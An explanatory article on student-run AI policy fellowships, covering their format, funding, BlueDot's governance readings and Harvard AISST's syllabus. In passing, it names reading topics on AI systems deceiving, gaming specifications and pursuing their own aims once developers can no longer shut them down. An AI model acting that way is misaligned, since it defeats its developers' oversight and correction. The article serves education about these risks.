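# AI governance and policy tracks in student-run AI safety fellowships

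## What a student AI policy fellowship is

A student AI policy fellowship is a selective reading and discussion programme on how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI). The organiser is a university club, most often an AI safety group, whose student members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. The club selects applicants and sorts them into small groups, called cohorts, that meet weekly, normally six to eight times. A facilitator, usually an older student or a recent graduate, leads each cohort's discussion. Meetings usually include food, and participants receive no course credit. Clubs also call the programme a governance fellowship or a policy track, and many run a separate technical fellowship on the machine-learning side of AI safety.

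The word "fellowship" is slightly misleading here, because student policy fellows get dinner, while research institutes use the word for something close to a job. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) takes law students, professionals and academics for 8 to 12 weeks of mentored research, and for a round on EU law it offered €1,200 a week plus travel. In the *DC Fellowship 2025/26* at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, fellows choose a research topic and work on it with a supervisor from GovAI or its network. The closest in name is the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where fellows have an expert supervisor and their own project. Those who spend the whole programme in Washington also get a desk and an extra $3,000.

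A club's fellowship differs from a university course, which has a lecturer, homework and a mark at the end. At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) puts a graduate student or an older undergraduate in charge of each cohort. CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*, at Columbia, requires no work outside the meetings. Because the fellowships carry no credit, no department has to approve the reading list, and the organisers can rewrite it each term.

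Some student fellowships are selective. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide apparently from 2024, collects the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, about 15 of whom voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They voted nine to two in favour of accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory fellowship. They also favoured an application that takes at least 15 minutes, even for clubs that aren't selective, because they expected people unwilling to spend that long on a form to drop out by about week three. Harvard's AISST has in the past received over 100 applications for its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* and accepted about half.

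### A two-hour meeting

The Queensland AI Safety Initiative (QuASI), a student-led group at the University of Queensland in Australia, says its participants meet on campus once a week for two hours. They read research papers in silence for the first hour and discuss them in the second. A club member with experience in AI safety research leads the discussion. The club provides dinner and requires no preparation.

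QuASI gives this timetable for its eight-week technical fellowship. Its AI policy fellowship probably splits the evening the same way, since all of QuASI's reading fellowships meet for two hours a week. The technical programme is open to machine-learning researchers, science students, managers who want a stronger technical grounding, and students considering a career in the field.

*AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organisers favoured having participants read silently during the session, by nine votes to two. They reported that many participants don't read thoroughly at home. When everyone has just finished the same text, the discussion can start from common ground. The organisers also recommended paper copies because students with open laptops drift to other tabs. But the guide acknowledges that a large share of groups, perhaps most, don't read in session. An organiser at the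 University of Buenos Aires commented on the guide that most participants there do the reading in advance, though almost none do the exercises. All of this is the experience of a few organisers, and the guide doesn't compare what students remember under the two formats.

Online cohorts tend to assign the reading as homework. In one summer round, AISST offered weekly two-hour meetings in person, which included time for the reading, and weekly one-hour meetings online, with about an hour of reading beforehand.

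AISST's draft syllabus for its policy fellowship lists a length for each item. The first four items of week one, a video on neural networks and three articles, total about 57 minutes. At that rate, eight weeks allow only about eight hours of material for all of AI policy, so including one item means leaving out another.

### What there is to read about

Technical safety work tries to make the AI system itself behave safely. Topics in the technical fellowship in AISST's summer round included interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and goal misgeneralisation, where a system that seemed to learn one goal in training pursues a different one in a new setting. Governance work acts on the people and institutions around the system, through laws, standards, treaties and company rules. The policy fellowship in the same round covered the pace of AI progress, threats from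 misuse and misalignment (a system's failure to pursue what its designers intended), audits and evaluations, and semiconductor policy. Audits involve both kinds of work, since an engineer has to design a test for dangerous abilities and someone else has to decide which companies must run it and what happens when a model fails.

Policy discussions often focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build them, so regulating them is manageable, and new dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first. Because each major release changes which models count as frontier, a reading on what they can do may be out of date before the next cohort gets to it.

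Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They often count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a chip. Compute interests policy people because it depends on physical hardware. Anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it, because it is a file, whereas advanced chips come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Compute governance covers policies such as stopping chip shipments at a border or requiring companies to report training runs above a certain number of operations.

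The largest choice in any syllabus is between catastrophic risk and near-term regulation. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, through misuse, loss of control, conflict or concentration of power. For example, a terrorist group could get a model's help in designing a pathogen, or an AI system could pursue its own aim after its developers can no longer shut it down. Near-term regulation is law and policy on harms that AI already causes, such as hiring software that rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, or an app that turns a classmate's photograph into a fake sexual image.

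Some policy tools address both catastrophic risk and near-term harms. A duty to test a system before release could catch a biased hiring tool as well as a model that gives out dangerous information about viruses. But the readings hardly overlap. An organiser who plans eight weeks around catastrophic risk will look for readings on chips, model evaluations and agreements between states. For near-term regulation, the obvious readings cover discrimination law, privacy law, copyright cases and consumer protection, much of which is partly familiar to law students but not to computer scientists. Two weeks on copyright would take up a quarter of an eight-hour programme.

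AI safety groups openly favour a focus on catastrophic risk. The organisers in *AI Safety University Organizing* agreed, by nine votes to a half (they allowed split votes), that a group's advertising should mention catastrophic concerns explicitly. They were almost as keen to hold joint socials or speaker events with a campus AI ethics club. They were warier of running a joint introductory programme with a group whose focus is very different, because that could dilute their own focus. The Buenos Aires group at first presented its course more broadly, as a general look at how AI might change society. One regular attendee, a physics professor, came to learn about reducing bias in her research and found, according to the organiser, that AI safety was "much bigger than she expected".

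### Who supports the clubs

Until July 2025, many of the clubs paid for their weekly dinners with money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. That month, Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme and handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024. Kairos describes its purpose as bringing talent into AI safety and policy.

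Kairos's programme for student clubs is Pathfinder. It is also a fellowship, but its fellows are the club organisers, not the students who come to read. Kairos built Pathfinder by combining Open Philanthropy's money with its own mentoring scheme, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which had already helped organisers at more than 35 universities.

At the July 2025 launch, Kairos promised each group an initial $500, with longer-term funding once the organisers had drafted a budget with their mentor's help. A club that isn't a legal entity receives a payment card with a spending cap through a partner charity, so organisers don't have to put group expenses through a personal bank account. Some graduate students can also get a stipend for their time. Under the 2025 terms, Kairos asked mentors, who are experienced organisers, to hold three weekly hour-long calls and then a call every month or two.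 It paid them $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* also offers workshops, a Slack community and a library of articles on running a group, and Kairos has hosted a retreat for organisers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Policy groups qualify for the Pathfinder Fellowship on the same terms as technical ones. Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* lists AI policy next to technical safety, AI security and AI welfare among the subjects a group may focus on, and Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the form for the autumn 2026 round, still names both technical and policy groups. The stated requirements concern the organiser, who must have a strong interest in AI safety and know enough to explain its core risk concerns to a beginner. A club is formally free to teach what it likes, but the money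 goes to people who already take catastrophic risk seriously, and their syllabuses probably reflect that.

By Kairos's own figures, the programme's autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By September 2026 Kairos reported more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 at the start, and announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. The money is for the whole organisation, which also runs a large research mentoring programme and a series of workshops, and Kairos didn't say how much will go to student clubs. It plans to hire regional organisers who each look after many groups, and to start new clubs at top universities.

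It is harder to tell what the funding achieves. Kairos counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It calls the estimate conservative, and staff checked each name by hand after an AI agent did the first search. But the count covers all of Kairos's programmes, and it doesn't show whether eight evenings of reading on AI policy changed anyone's plans. Kairos also argued in April 2026 that the field was now shorter of generalists than of researchers. This gives it some reason to care about students who won't do technical work, although by generalists it means people who can run projects and organisations, not necessarily people who can draft a bill.

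### How many there are, and what to ask about them

No count of student groups with a policy track appears to exist. The published numbers cover AI safety groups of every kind. *AI Safety University Organizing* put the total at about 70. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, from July 2026, only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have such a group. The two figures cover different populations, so they don't give a growth rate. Neither is much use for estimating the number of policy fellowships, because some safety groups teach only the technical side and some policy programmes are run by separate clubs. Yale, for example, has an AI policy club, meant particularly for students without a technical background, and a separate club for long-term risk and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Yale students explore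 AI through clubs and fellowships*.

So the programmes have to be looked at one at a time, and four questions are worth putting to each.

Most organisers in *AI Safety University Organizing* thought that courses from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety and governance online, were a strong base for their own. They split 6.5 to 6 on whether a club should leave those courses largely unchanged. A fellowship's reading list may therefore have been chosen mostly by BlueDot rather than by the students who run the fellowship.

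A policy fellowship has to decide how much technical knowledge to assume and how much to teach. Students will struggle to form an opinion on a reporting threshold in FLOP without some idea of what a training run is, but each week spent on neural networks takes a week away from policy.

Clubs readily list the student backgrounds they welcome but are much less likely to publish who attended, so any account of which students take part will be partial for most programmes.

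A syllabus is decent evidence of how a programme divides its weeks between catastrophic risk and near-term regulation, or at least of what the organisers wanted people to read. There is usually no record of what a cohort actually talks about, which can shift when someone asks about a topic such as deepfakes.

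## The BlueDot Impact governance course as a source of readings

BlueDot Impact says it was founded in 2022, but its governance course dates from late 2021. *AI Governance Course* announced it on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The course was about transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The author knew of no introduction to the field that was broad and deep, included career advice, and could be offered by organisers to large numbers of people.

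The new programme ran online for 11 weeks and took two to four hours a week. It had eight weeks of readings and group discussions and a four-week final project, which presumably overlapped by a week. A sister course already covered the technical side of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On 29 November 2021, the sister course's organisers added a line to their announcement, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, to say that the governance curriculum was out.

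AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot's page for the 2024 rounds, describes a 12-week course that took about five hours a week. Participants spent two to three hours a week on readings and exercises and two hours on a video call with around five others and a facilitator. Experts at the University of Cambridge and GovAI had helped design the curriculum. Each participant cost BlueDot roughly £600, and payment was optional. BlueDot aimed the course at policymakers, policy researchers and technical people who wanted to contribute to governance. It didn't list undergraduates, but it expected at least a quarter of those it accepted to fall outside the listed groups.

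BlueDot Impact still runs a facilitated governance course. In December 2025 it advertised the course, then called *AI Governance*, as taking less than 30 hours. The autumn 2026 version, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, and BlueDot was accepting applications until 15 November. BlueDot also offers *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour general introduction, alongside the governance course. Most people start with *AGI Strategy* and then specialise, according to BlueDot. In July 2026 BlueDot still recommended taking *AGI Strategy* before the governance course, but the autumn course has no prerequisites, according to its page.

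### The 2023 syllabus and its argument

The fullest account of the 2023 version is a participant's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, which lists every reading and gives a reading time for each week. The first week introduces machine learning, partly through a paper by Ben Buchanan on what AI means for national security. The next two weeks cover reasons to worry about AI. In week two, participants read about how AI might worsen older catastrophic risks, and about specification gaming, where a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers didn't want. Week three covers why engineers may struggle to prevent this, with readings by Jacob Steinhardt on how deception could emerge in AI systems and Holden Karnofsky on why safety is hard to measure.

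Week four is the first on policy and covers standards and regulation. The main readings are two pieces on evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities, and *Frontier AI Regulation* by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The basic idea is that a government sets safety rules for the most capable models and someone tests each model against them.

Week five starts from a weakness of the national laws covered in week four, which bind only the companies that a government can reach. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023) lists the same sessions and gives the purpose of each. For week five, it gives the concern that developers in countries without adequate guardrails "could still cause global damage". This is the "regulatory gap" in the titles of weeks five and six.

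BlueDot's overview of the syllabus, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*, sets out two ways of closing it. One is for a "cautious coalition" of countries to stay ahead in AI and use its lead to reduce the risks. To stay ahead, it could restrict exports of advanced chips, protect its companies' secrets and attract skilled immigrants. This explains the mix of readings in week five, which BlueDot called non-proliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy for stopping a technology from spreading. The readings include a primer on chips, an introduction to compute governance by Lennart Heim and an article by Remco Zwetsloot on competing for technical talent.

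The alternative is to enlarge the coalition through treaties, and a treaty on AI needs a way to detect violations. In week six participants read Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take To Catch a Chinchilla?*, which describes how monitoring compute could verify that a country follows agreed rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model.) They also read Ben Garfinkel's tour of new cryptographic technologies. A government or company will be reluctant to admit inspectors who could copy its models, so BlueDot had in mind privacy-preserving verification, which would let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing everything else. The week also includes historical case studies of technology governance and an introduction to basic models of international cooperation.

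The argument justifies the order of the weeks, but both remedies depend heavily on chips. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with far less computing power, inspections that look for large training runs would be less effective, and so would export controls. Secure laboratories and skilled immigrants would still help the coalition, but they wouldn't help anyone check whether a rival was keeping a promise.

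The two remedies could also conflict. A government that can't buy advanced chips might sign a treaty to regain access, or it might build its own chip industry and trust the coalition less. BlueDot presented the two approaches as options to examine, and a facilitator could spend a full meeting on whether a country can pursue both at once.

The readings for week seven are proposals that don't fit this line of argument. They include Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Luke Muehlhauser's 12 tentative ideas for US policy, OpenAI's charter and Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the field. BlueDot's overview also mentions a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The participant added a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro on provably safe systems, an early example of someone adapting the list.

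The last week of readings covers careers in American, European and China-related policy, in strategy research, and in technical work that supports governance. Participants then chose a track for their project. The participant behind the record chose field-building, the work of bringing more people and institutions into a field, and so read about how public health became a field.

### How the 2023 reading time divides

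The eight weeks come to 695 minutes, or a little over eleven and a half hours.

| Week | Subject | Minutes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning | 100 | 14% |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks | 80 | 12% |
| 3 | Why safety is hard | 80 | 12% |
| 4 | Standards and regulation | 100 | 14% |
| 5 | Non-proliferation | 100 | 14% |
| 6 | International agreements | 100 | 14% |
| 7 | Further proposals | 60 | 9% |
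| 8 | Careers | 75 | 11% |

The reading times are estimates. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, the organisation's own archive, lists two hours for machine learning and the participant lists 100 minutes, but their figures for the other weeks nearly match. Machine learning takes between a seventh and a fifth of the reading time by either estimate, depending on whether the careers week is included, which is a modest share for students who have never studied the subject.

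The two weeks on closing regulatory gaps take up 200 minutes, twice as much as domestic regulation. Participants also spent more time reading about careers than about all the proposals in week seven, which include slowing AI down. The emphasis on careers makes sense for a course meant to move people into the field, but less for a club whose members mostly want to understand AI policy, so a club organiser short of time could cut the careers week first.

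An hour of in-session reading at each of eight meetings would cover only about two-thirds of the 2023 list, so most clubs would have to cut some of the readings.

No title in the eight weeks mentions discrimination, citizens' privacy, copyright or workers' rights. Where BlueDot's overview mentions privacy, it means the secrets of a state or company under inspection. The article on talent comes closest to labour policy, but it is about the supply of skilled workers, not AI's possible effects on jobs.

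BlueDot openly described the subject of the course as "extreme risks from AI", and given that focus the omission is reasonable. But the course was titled just *AI Governance*, and a campus club that borrows its readings for an "AI policy fellowship" may attract students who expect to discuss deepfakes or biased hiring software. Clubs disagree about whether the fellowships should cover those topics.

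### What changed in 2025 and 2026

According to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, the organisation last updated that version in April 2025. This is presumably the version BlueDot has since archived as *AI Governance (2024-2025)*. It again has eight units, but the listed reading times add up to 17.5 hours, 50% more than in 2023.

The course is no longer organized around the argument about regulatory gaps. Chips and treaties, which filled two weeks in 2023, now share BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* with six other core readings, including an essay on "if-then" commitments and several plans for avoiding superintelligent AI. The freed space went largely to material on existing institutions. *Unit 6*, the longest at two and a half hours, covers governance inside frontier AI companies, including responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more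 dangerous. *Unit 4* adds readings on resilience, meaning how a society copes with AI risks it fails to prevent.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covers how governments regulate AI today, which was probably the biggest gap in the 2023 list. The core readings include a global tracker of regulation and an article on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. The optional readings include summaries of the EU's AI Act, China's AI rules and the OECD's principles, as well as a fact sheet on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, three months before the update. Because a unit on current law goes out of date quickly, a club that copied this list for a later term would have had to check each item.

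The 2025 version of BlueDot Impact's course covers present harms mostly in optional readings. One of the seven core readings in *Unit 2*, on the promise and perils of AI, is *What risks does AI pose?*, whose title is broad enough to include harms that AI already causes. The optional readings include an article on three men wrongly arrested because of AI, a literature review on AI and inequality at work, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. The unit has more than two hours of required material, so most participants probably never opened the optional readings.

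The core list in that unit is more balanced in another way, because it includes *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go well, and an argument that transformative AI is very hard to achieve. Judging by their titles, the 2023 core readings on risk included nothing so plainly sceptical. A student who doubts that catastrophe is likely would have found more support in the 2025 version, but still little about the harms that might concern them more.

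The 2026 curriculum is less suited to beginners than before. The online table of contents for BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* lists units on power concentration, races between developers and "contested questions", such as how to handle models that anyone can download. Some parts were still unfinished, including the one on the prospects for international governance. *Unit 1* opens with a reading on takeoff speeds, or how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and lists no primer on machine learning. BlueDot says participants need no technical qualification but that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help. A club that uses this list with first-year students will need to add an introduction to how the systems work.

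### How the list reached campuses

In 2021 the full curriculum was hard to find. One reader who returned to the announcement to look for it reported reaching it only through a link within a link in a footnote. By October 2023 student organisers could find it in a resource list from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups at universities and elsewhere. It came directly after the technical curriculum, for which the Centre also listed a ready-made version that participants could read within a two-hour meeting. The Centre listed no such version for governance, so organisers who wanted in-session reading apparently had to shorten the readings themselves.

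The Wisconsin page, from November 2023, shows one campus adopting the list. It has the course's eight weekly sessions followed by a project with four tracks, and it credits its pictures to the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative. Michelle Nie also brought the list into a university classroom, in a course she taught at Sciences Po in France in June 2024. She published the slides in *AI Governance* as a companion to the 2023 curriculum, free for reading groups to adapt.

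BlueDot encourages this sort of copying. Student societies were already welcome to run their own versions in 2024, and BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* lets them use the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking. They have to credit BlueDot and give the course its own name so that nobody mistakes it for the official one. A group with a good case can apply for money for a venue, snacks or a stipend.

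BlueDot would like organisers to email it the number of people who finished the course, but it doesn't require this, so it may not know how many campuses use its readings. Its sample advertisement for a student society, set at the fictional Greendale Community College, is for a course based on AGI Strategy. Clubs that follow the example may teach a general introduction where they would once have taught governance.

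Some groups get the readings through AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab), which coordinates courses for many local groups. *AI Safety Collab 2025 local organizer sign ups open* offered groups a technical track or a policy track, and the policy track used BlueDot's curriculum. Each track had eight weeks of classes and an optional four-week project. Local organisers advertised the course from templates, supplied facilitators if possible and held one-to-one conversations with keen participants at the end. AIS Collab's spring round began on 31 March 2025, just before BlueDot's April update, so policy participants may have read either version.

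A second round ran from August to October. *AI Safety Collab 2025 summer local organizer sign ups open*, published by ENAIS, the European network behind the project, reported a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10. The spring announcement gave the same figures, so they probably describe earlier rounds. Neither announcement gives separate figures for policy and technical participants.

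By mid-2025 some organisers thought that people who had finished an introduction like BlueDot's had nowhere to go next. Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025), in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, offered a second-level course with two to four hours of reading before each of its eight main sessions. They had considered using a draft curriculum on AI law from Legal Priorities (now LawAI), but found it best suited to US lawyers and wanted a more global course.

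Deep Dive covers subjects that the 2023 BlueDot list barely touched, including disinformation, AI in warfare and the effect of AI on political systems. The sessions on law, economics and counterarguments to regulating AI are optional, and it seems a pity that an advanced course doesn't require the last of these. The organisers called their pilot successful, but it had only one cohort and they gave no figures for it. Demand is better documented, since ENAIS counted more than 80 expressions of interest within a few weeks. When a reader asked for an introductory course to take first, someone suggested AIS Collab's summer programme, which uses a BlueDot curriculum.

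### Outcomes

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a follow-up study of its governance participants, but it published one on the technical course in May 2024. The main result of *2022 AI alignment course impact* is that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%.

BlueDot had received 450 applications for the 2022 course and offered 342 places. From the CVs and career plans in the application forms, it judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni, and it also searched their LinkedIn profiles and personal websites for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It counted 123 people working on safety more or less full-time. (That is 36% of 342, not 37%, but the difference hardly matters.)

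The headline suggests a larger effect than BlueDot's own analysis does. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believed that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. Even all 20 make up only about 6% of the people who received an offer.

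The study has no comparison group. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who didn't get a place, although the comparison would have been imperfect, since selectors presumably prefer people who are likely to enter the field anyway. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, and interest in AI safety grew a great deal, so some of the 105 would have entered the field without the course. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended or did the readings, so some of the 123 may have skipped much of the course.

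There are other reasons not to apply the figure to governance students. The technical course had its own curriculum, written by Richard Ngo, and its organisers expected it to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning. People with those skills can apply to safety research teams fairly directly, while a politics student may first need a law degree or several years in a ministry. It's also harder to say when a civil servant with a broad portfolio counts as working on AI safety. Many undergraduates would still be at university two years later. Campus clubs also select their members differently and rely on student facilitators, so even a good study of BlueDot's online governance course would be only a rough guide to the clubs' own courses.

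In autumn 2026 BlueDot claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. The figure covers all of its courses, and the page doesn't define an impactful role. The evidence for the governance course specifically is mainly testimonials. The 2024 course page quotes Matthew Bradbury, an economist who moved to the British government's AI directorate and called the course the first step in his AI safety career. He took BlueDot's own course, not a campus version of it.

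## Harvard: the AI Safety Student Team's policy fellowship

AISST has its own syllabus for its policy fellowship, but at least two readings in an older draft, by Ben Buchanan and by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, also appear in BlueDot's 2023 governance course. The fellowship runs for eight weeks every semester. Cohorts meet for two hours a week in AISST's Harvard Square office, with lunch or dinner, and have no work between meetings. AISST used to call it the Governance, Policy and Strategy (GPS) Fellowship, and the old name still appears in *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, AISST's spring 2026 page for the parallel technical programme.

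The group began without a policy programme. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* describes a club that encouraged undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety and deliberately emphasised research over general discussion of existential risk in its meetings. By autumn 2022, the Harvard group and its sister club at MIT also had two weekly governance cohorts. By the organisers' count, 15 people joined these cohorts and 14 stayed, while the technical fellowship enrolled about 130 that term and kept about 60. The governance sample is too small to show that governance students are more likely to stay, and an unusually large number of participants left the technical programme at MIT.

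In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that the group had 35 members and about 50 other students in its fellowship programme. A later, undated membership form puts membership at around 95. AISST generally expects applicants for membership to have finished one of the two introductory fellowships, so the eight-week fellowship is partly a way to recruit members. It has a separate application for people from the policy side. Members can use the office at any hour, attend weekly meetings on alignment research and policy proposals, and go on a weekend workshop each semester.

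According to *Our Mission*, AISST wants those members to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, such as new chemical or biological weapons, a gradual loss of human control as people delegate more decisions, and an AI system that turns against humanity.

### Who gets in

AISST says its policy fellowship has had over 100 applicants in the past and that it accepted about half. It doesn't say which year these figures come from. It gave the same figures for spring 2025 and spring 2026, and nearly the same ones for its technical fellowship. On the technical fellowship's spring 2026 page, AISST still says the programme has run four times, most recently in autumn 2023, so some of the text is clearly old. If the figures are roughly right, AISST is a little less selective than most organisers in *AI Safety University Organizing* thought an introductory fellowship should be.

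AISST says that previous work in AI or technology policy helps applicants but is "by no means required", and that past fellows came from public policy, law, political science and various technical fields. It invites people who already know the material to email about other ways to get involved. It doesn't publish how it chooses among applicants, so those it rejects can't tell whether their application was weak or the cohort was full.

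AISST asks for more background from participants in the technical fellowship, who should already know the basics of deep neural networks, stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In 2024, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* also included a "Week 0" introduction to machine learning for participants to work through before the main readings. AISST leaves the governance implications of technical problems out of the technical programme and expects the policy fellowship to be more useful to people mainly interested in governance.

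AISST's policy fellowship includes a short introduction to machine learning, but its technical fellowship covers no policy. Fellows can take both. Someone who designs tests for dangerous AI abilities could finish the technical fellowship without having discussed who should be required to run those tests.

Past policy fellows have come from Harvard College, the law, government and business schools, and doctoral programmes in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. AISST doesn't say how many came from each. The range is plausible, since other parts of the university refer students to AISST. *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), a handout from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, describes AISST as a community of "technical, law, and policy students". *Getting into AI law and policy*, from the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association, lists the AISST fellowship as one of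 three suggestions under "Start here".

The summer rounds are open to more people. In 2024 AISST took current and incoming students from Boston universities, plus recent graduates and professionals who would be in the city the following academic year. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, the call for summer 2025, has similar terms and an online option for everyone else. That summer the policy fellowship lasted seven weeks and the technical one eight.

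When schedules allow, AISST groups policy fellows with others of similar backgrounds. A cohort of law students can go straight to discussing whether an agency has the authority to act, and fellows with doctorates in machine learning don't have to watch a beginner's video on neural networks. Grouping probably also helps less confident students speak, because a second-year undergraduate may hesitate to argue about administrative law with someone about to qualify as a lawyer.

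The drawback of sorting cohorts by background is that each one lacks people who could correct its mistakes. Law students can draft a duty to audit AI systems for an ability without noticing that nobody knows how to test for it, and engineers can design a chip-tracking scheme that no agency has the power to impose. The facilitator then has to supply the missing knowledge, but few students know both subjects well. AISST hasn't published any comparison of mixed and sorted cohorts, but mixing looks like the better choice for the weeks on audits and semiconductors, where half the problem is technical.

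### What participants read

The opening weeks changed between two drafts of the syllabus. The older draft is probably from spring 2024, since its newest readings date from 2023, and the other is from summer 2025. Both have space for optional readings.

| Week | Older spring draft | Summer 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine learning and AI | 3Blue1Brown's video on neural networks; Buchanan's *The AI Triad*; Ngo on the deep learning revolution; Henshall's four charts on AI progress | The same video; the summary of *The AI Triad*; Henshall's charts; Sevilla and colleagues on whether scaling can continue to 2030 |
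| 2. Risks from advanced AI | Two extracts from Hendrycks and colleagues on catastrophic risks; Chan and colleagues on harms from systems that act more independently; Cotra on why alignment could be hard | Five extracts from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*; one from Hendrycks and colleagues; the same readings by Chan and colleagues and by Cotra |
| 3. Standards and regulation | *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues; section 4 of President Biden's executive order | *From Principles to Rules* by Schuett and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues on managing extreme risks; Baker's guide to the Biden order; Bullock and colleagues on regulators' existing powers |

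Week four of the older draft covered audits and evaluations and opened with half an hour on *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. AISST told participants to pause for discussion partway through that paper and partway through the previous week's 55-minute reading of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The pauses suit in-session reading, because few people can read a policy paper silently for most of an hour and then discuss its opening pages well.

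Some evidence from the technical fellowship suggests that participants like the format. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* reports that participants in Harvard's reading groups rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average rating for how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 afterwards. The organisers warned that part of the rise was likely due to selection effects, as could happen if the least interested people left before the survey. They also thought that good facilitators, a high admissions bar and printed readings mattered, and didn't know whether silent reading would work in online groups.

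The readings for the risk week grew a lot between the drafts. AISST estimated that those in the older draft take 52 minutes. In the summer 2025 draft, it assigned about 24 pages of the *International Scientific Report* and 40 minutes of other material. At two minutes a page, roughly the pace AISST assumes elsewhere, that comes to nearly an hour and a half. This would leave half an hour of a two-hour meeting for discussion, so either participants skimmed or the organisers cut something before the summer began.

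The pages AISST assigned are a good guide to what it considers central. An international panel of experts wrote the report as a survey for governments, and it covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones. AISST assigned the sections on malicious use, loss of control, jobs, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the concentration of the AI market. It left out the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The assigned pages include a few on fake images, which the report treats as malicious use, so participants would have read about some near-term harms in week two. The 2025 version is broader than the older draft, whose extracts all came from papers about advanced or unusually independent systems.

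The regulation week was partly out of date because Baker's guide explains the Biden order, which President Trump had revoked before the summer fellowship began. A cohort could still study the order as an example of what a president can do without Congress, but only if the facilitator pointed out that it had been revoked.

The other changes to that week hold up better. Schuett and colleagues are more cautious than *Frontier AI Regulation*, recommending that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks low, and write detailed rules once regulators understand what works. Bullock and colleagues ask what American agencies could do with their existing powers, a more practical question when Congress shows no sign of passing a law. BASIS, the student AI safety group at Berkeley, later based its syllabus on AISST's.

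### How the questions changed

AISST introduces the fellowship to applicants with a list of questions. The four for spring 2025 were how much progress to expect in AI over the next few years, what risks come from misuse and misalignment, how regulators can audit frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, and how new hardware mechanisms could keep malicious or irresponsible people from building powerful models. Such a mechanism might be a chip that reports its location, or one that refuses to join a very large cluster without permission.

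A year later the list had seven questions. The introductory ones about progress and risk remained, but the questions about audits and hardware mechanisms had gone. The new ones cover:

- the trade-offs between pausing AI development, American dominance and international cooperation
- how liability and private governance could give developers a reason to be careful
- how the United States can reduce AI risks while it competes with China
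- how computing power can serve as a lever, and how well American export controls have worked
- how early measures can keep "regulatory optionality" as AI advances

Regulatory optionality means making it easier for a government to regulate frontier AI later if it isn't ready to do so now or doesn't agree on how. AISST's examples are mandatory disclosures by AI companies and building expertise inside government. If officials already know which models a company is training and employ people who can read a safety report, they can act within months of a scare, whereas hiring alone may take a year if they start from nothing. One worry is that politicians will treat disclosure as sufficient. Companies might also shape the reporting rules so that officials receive many documents but little useful information. Even so, a disclosure law is much easier to pass than a licensing system, and California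 adopted a disclosure law for frontier developers in September 2025.

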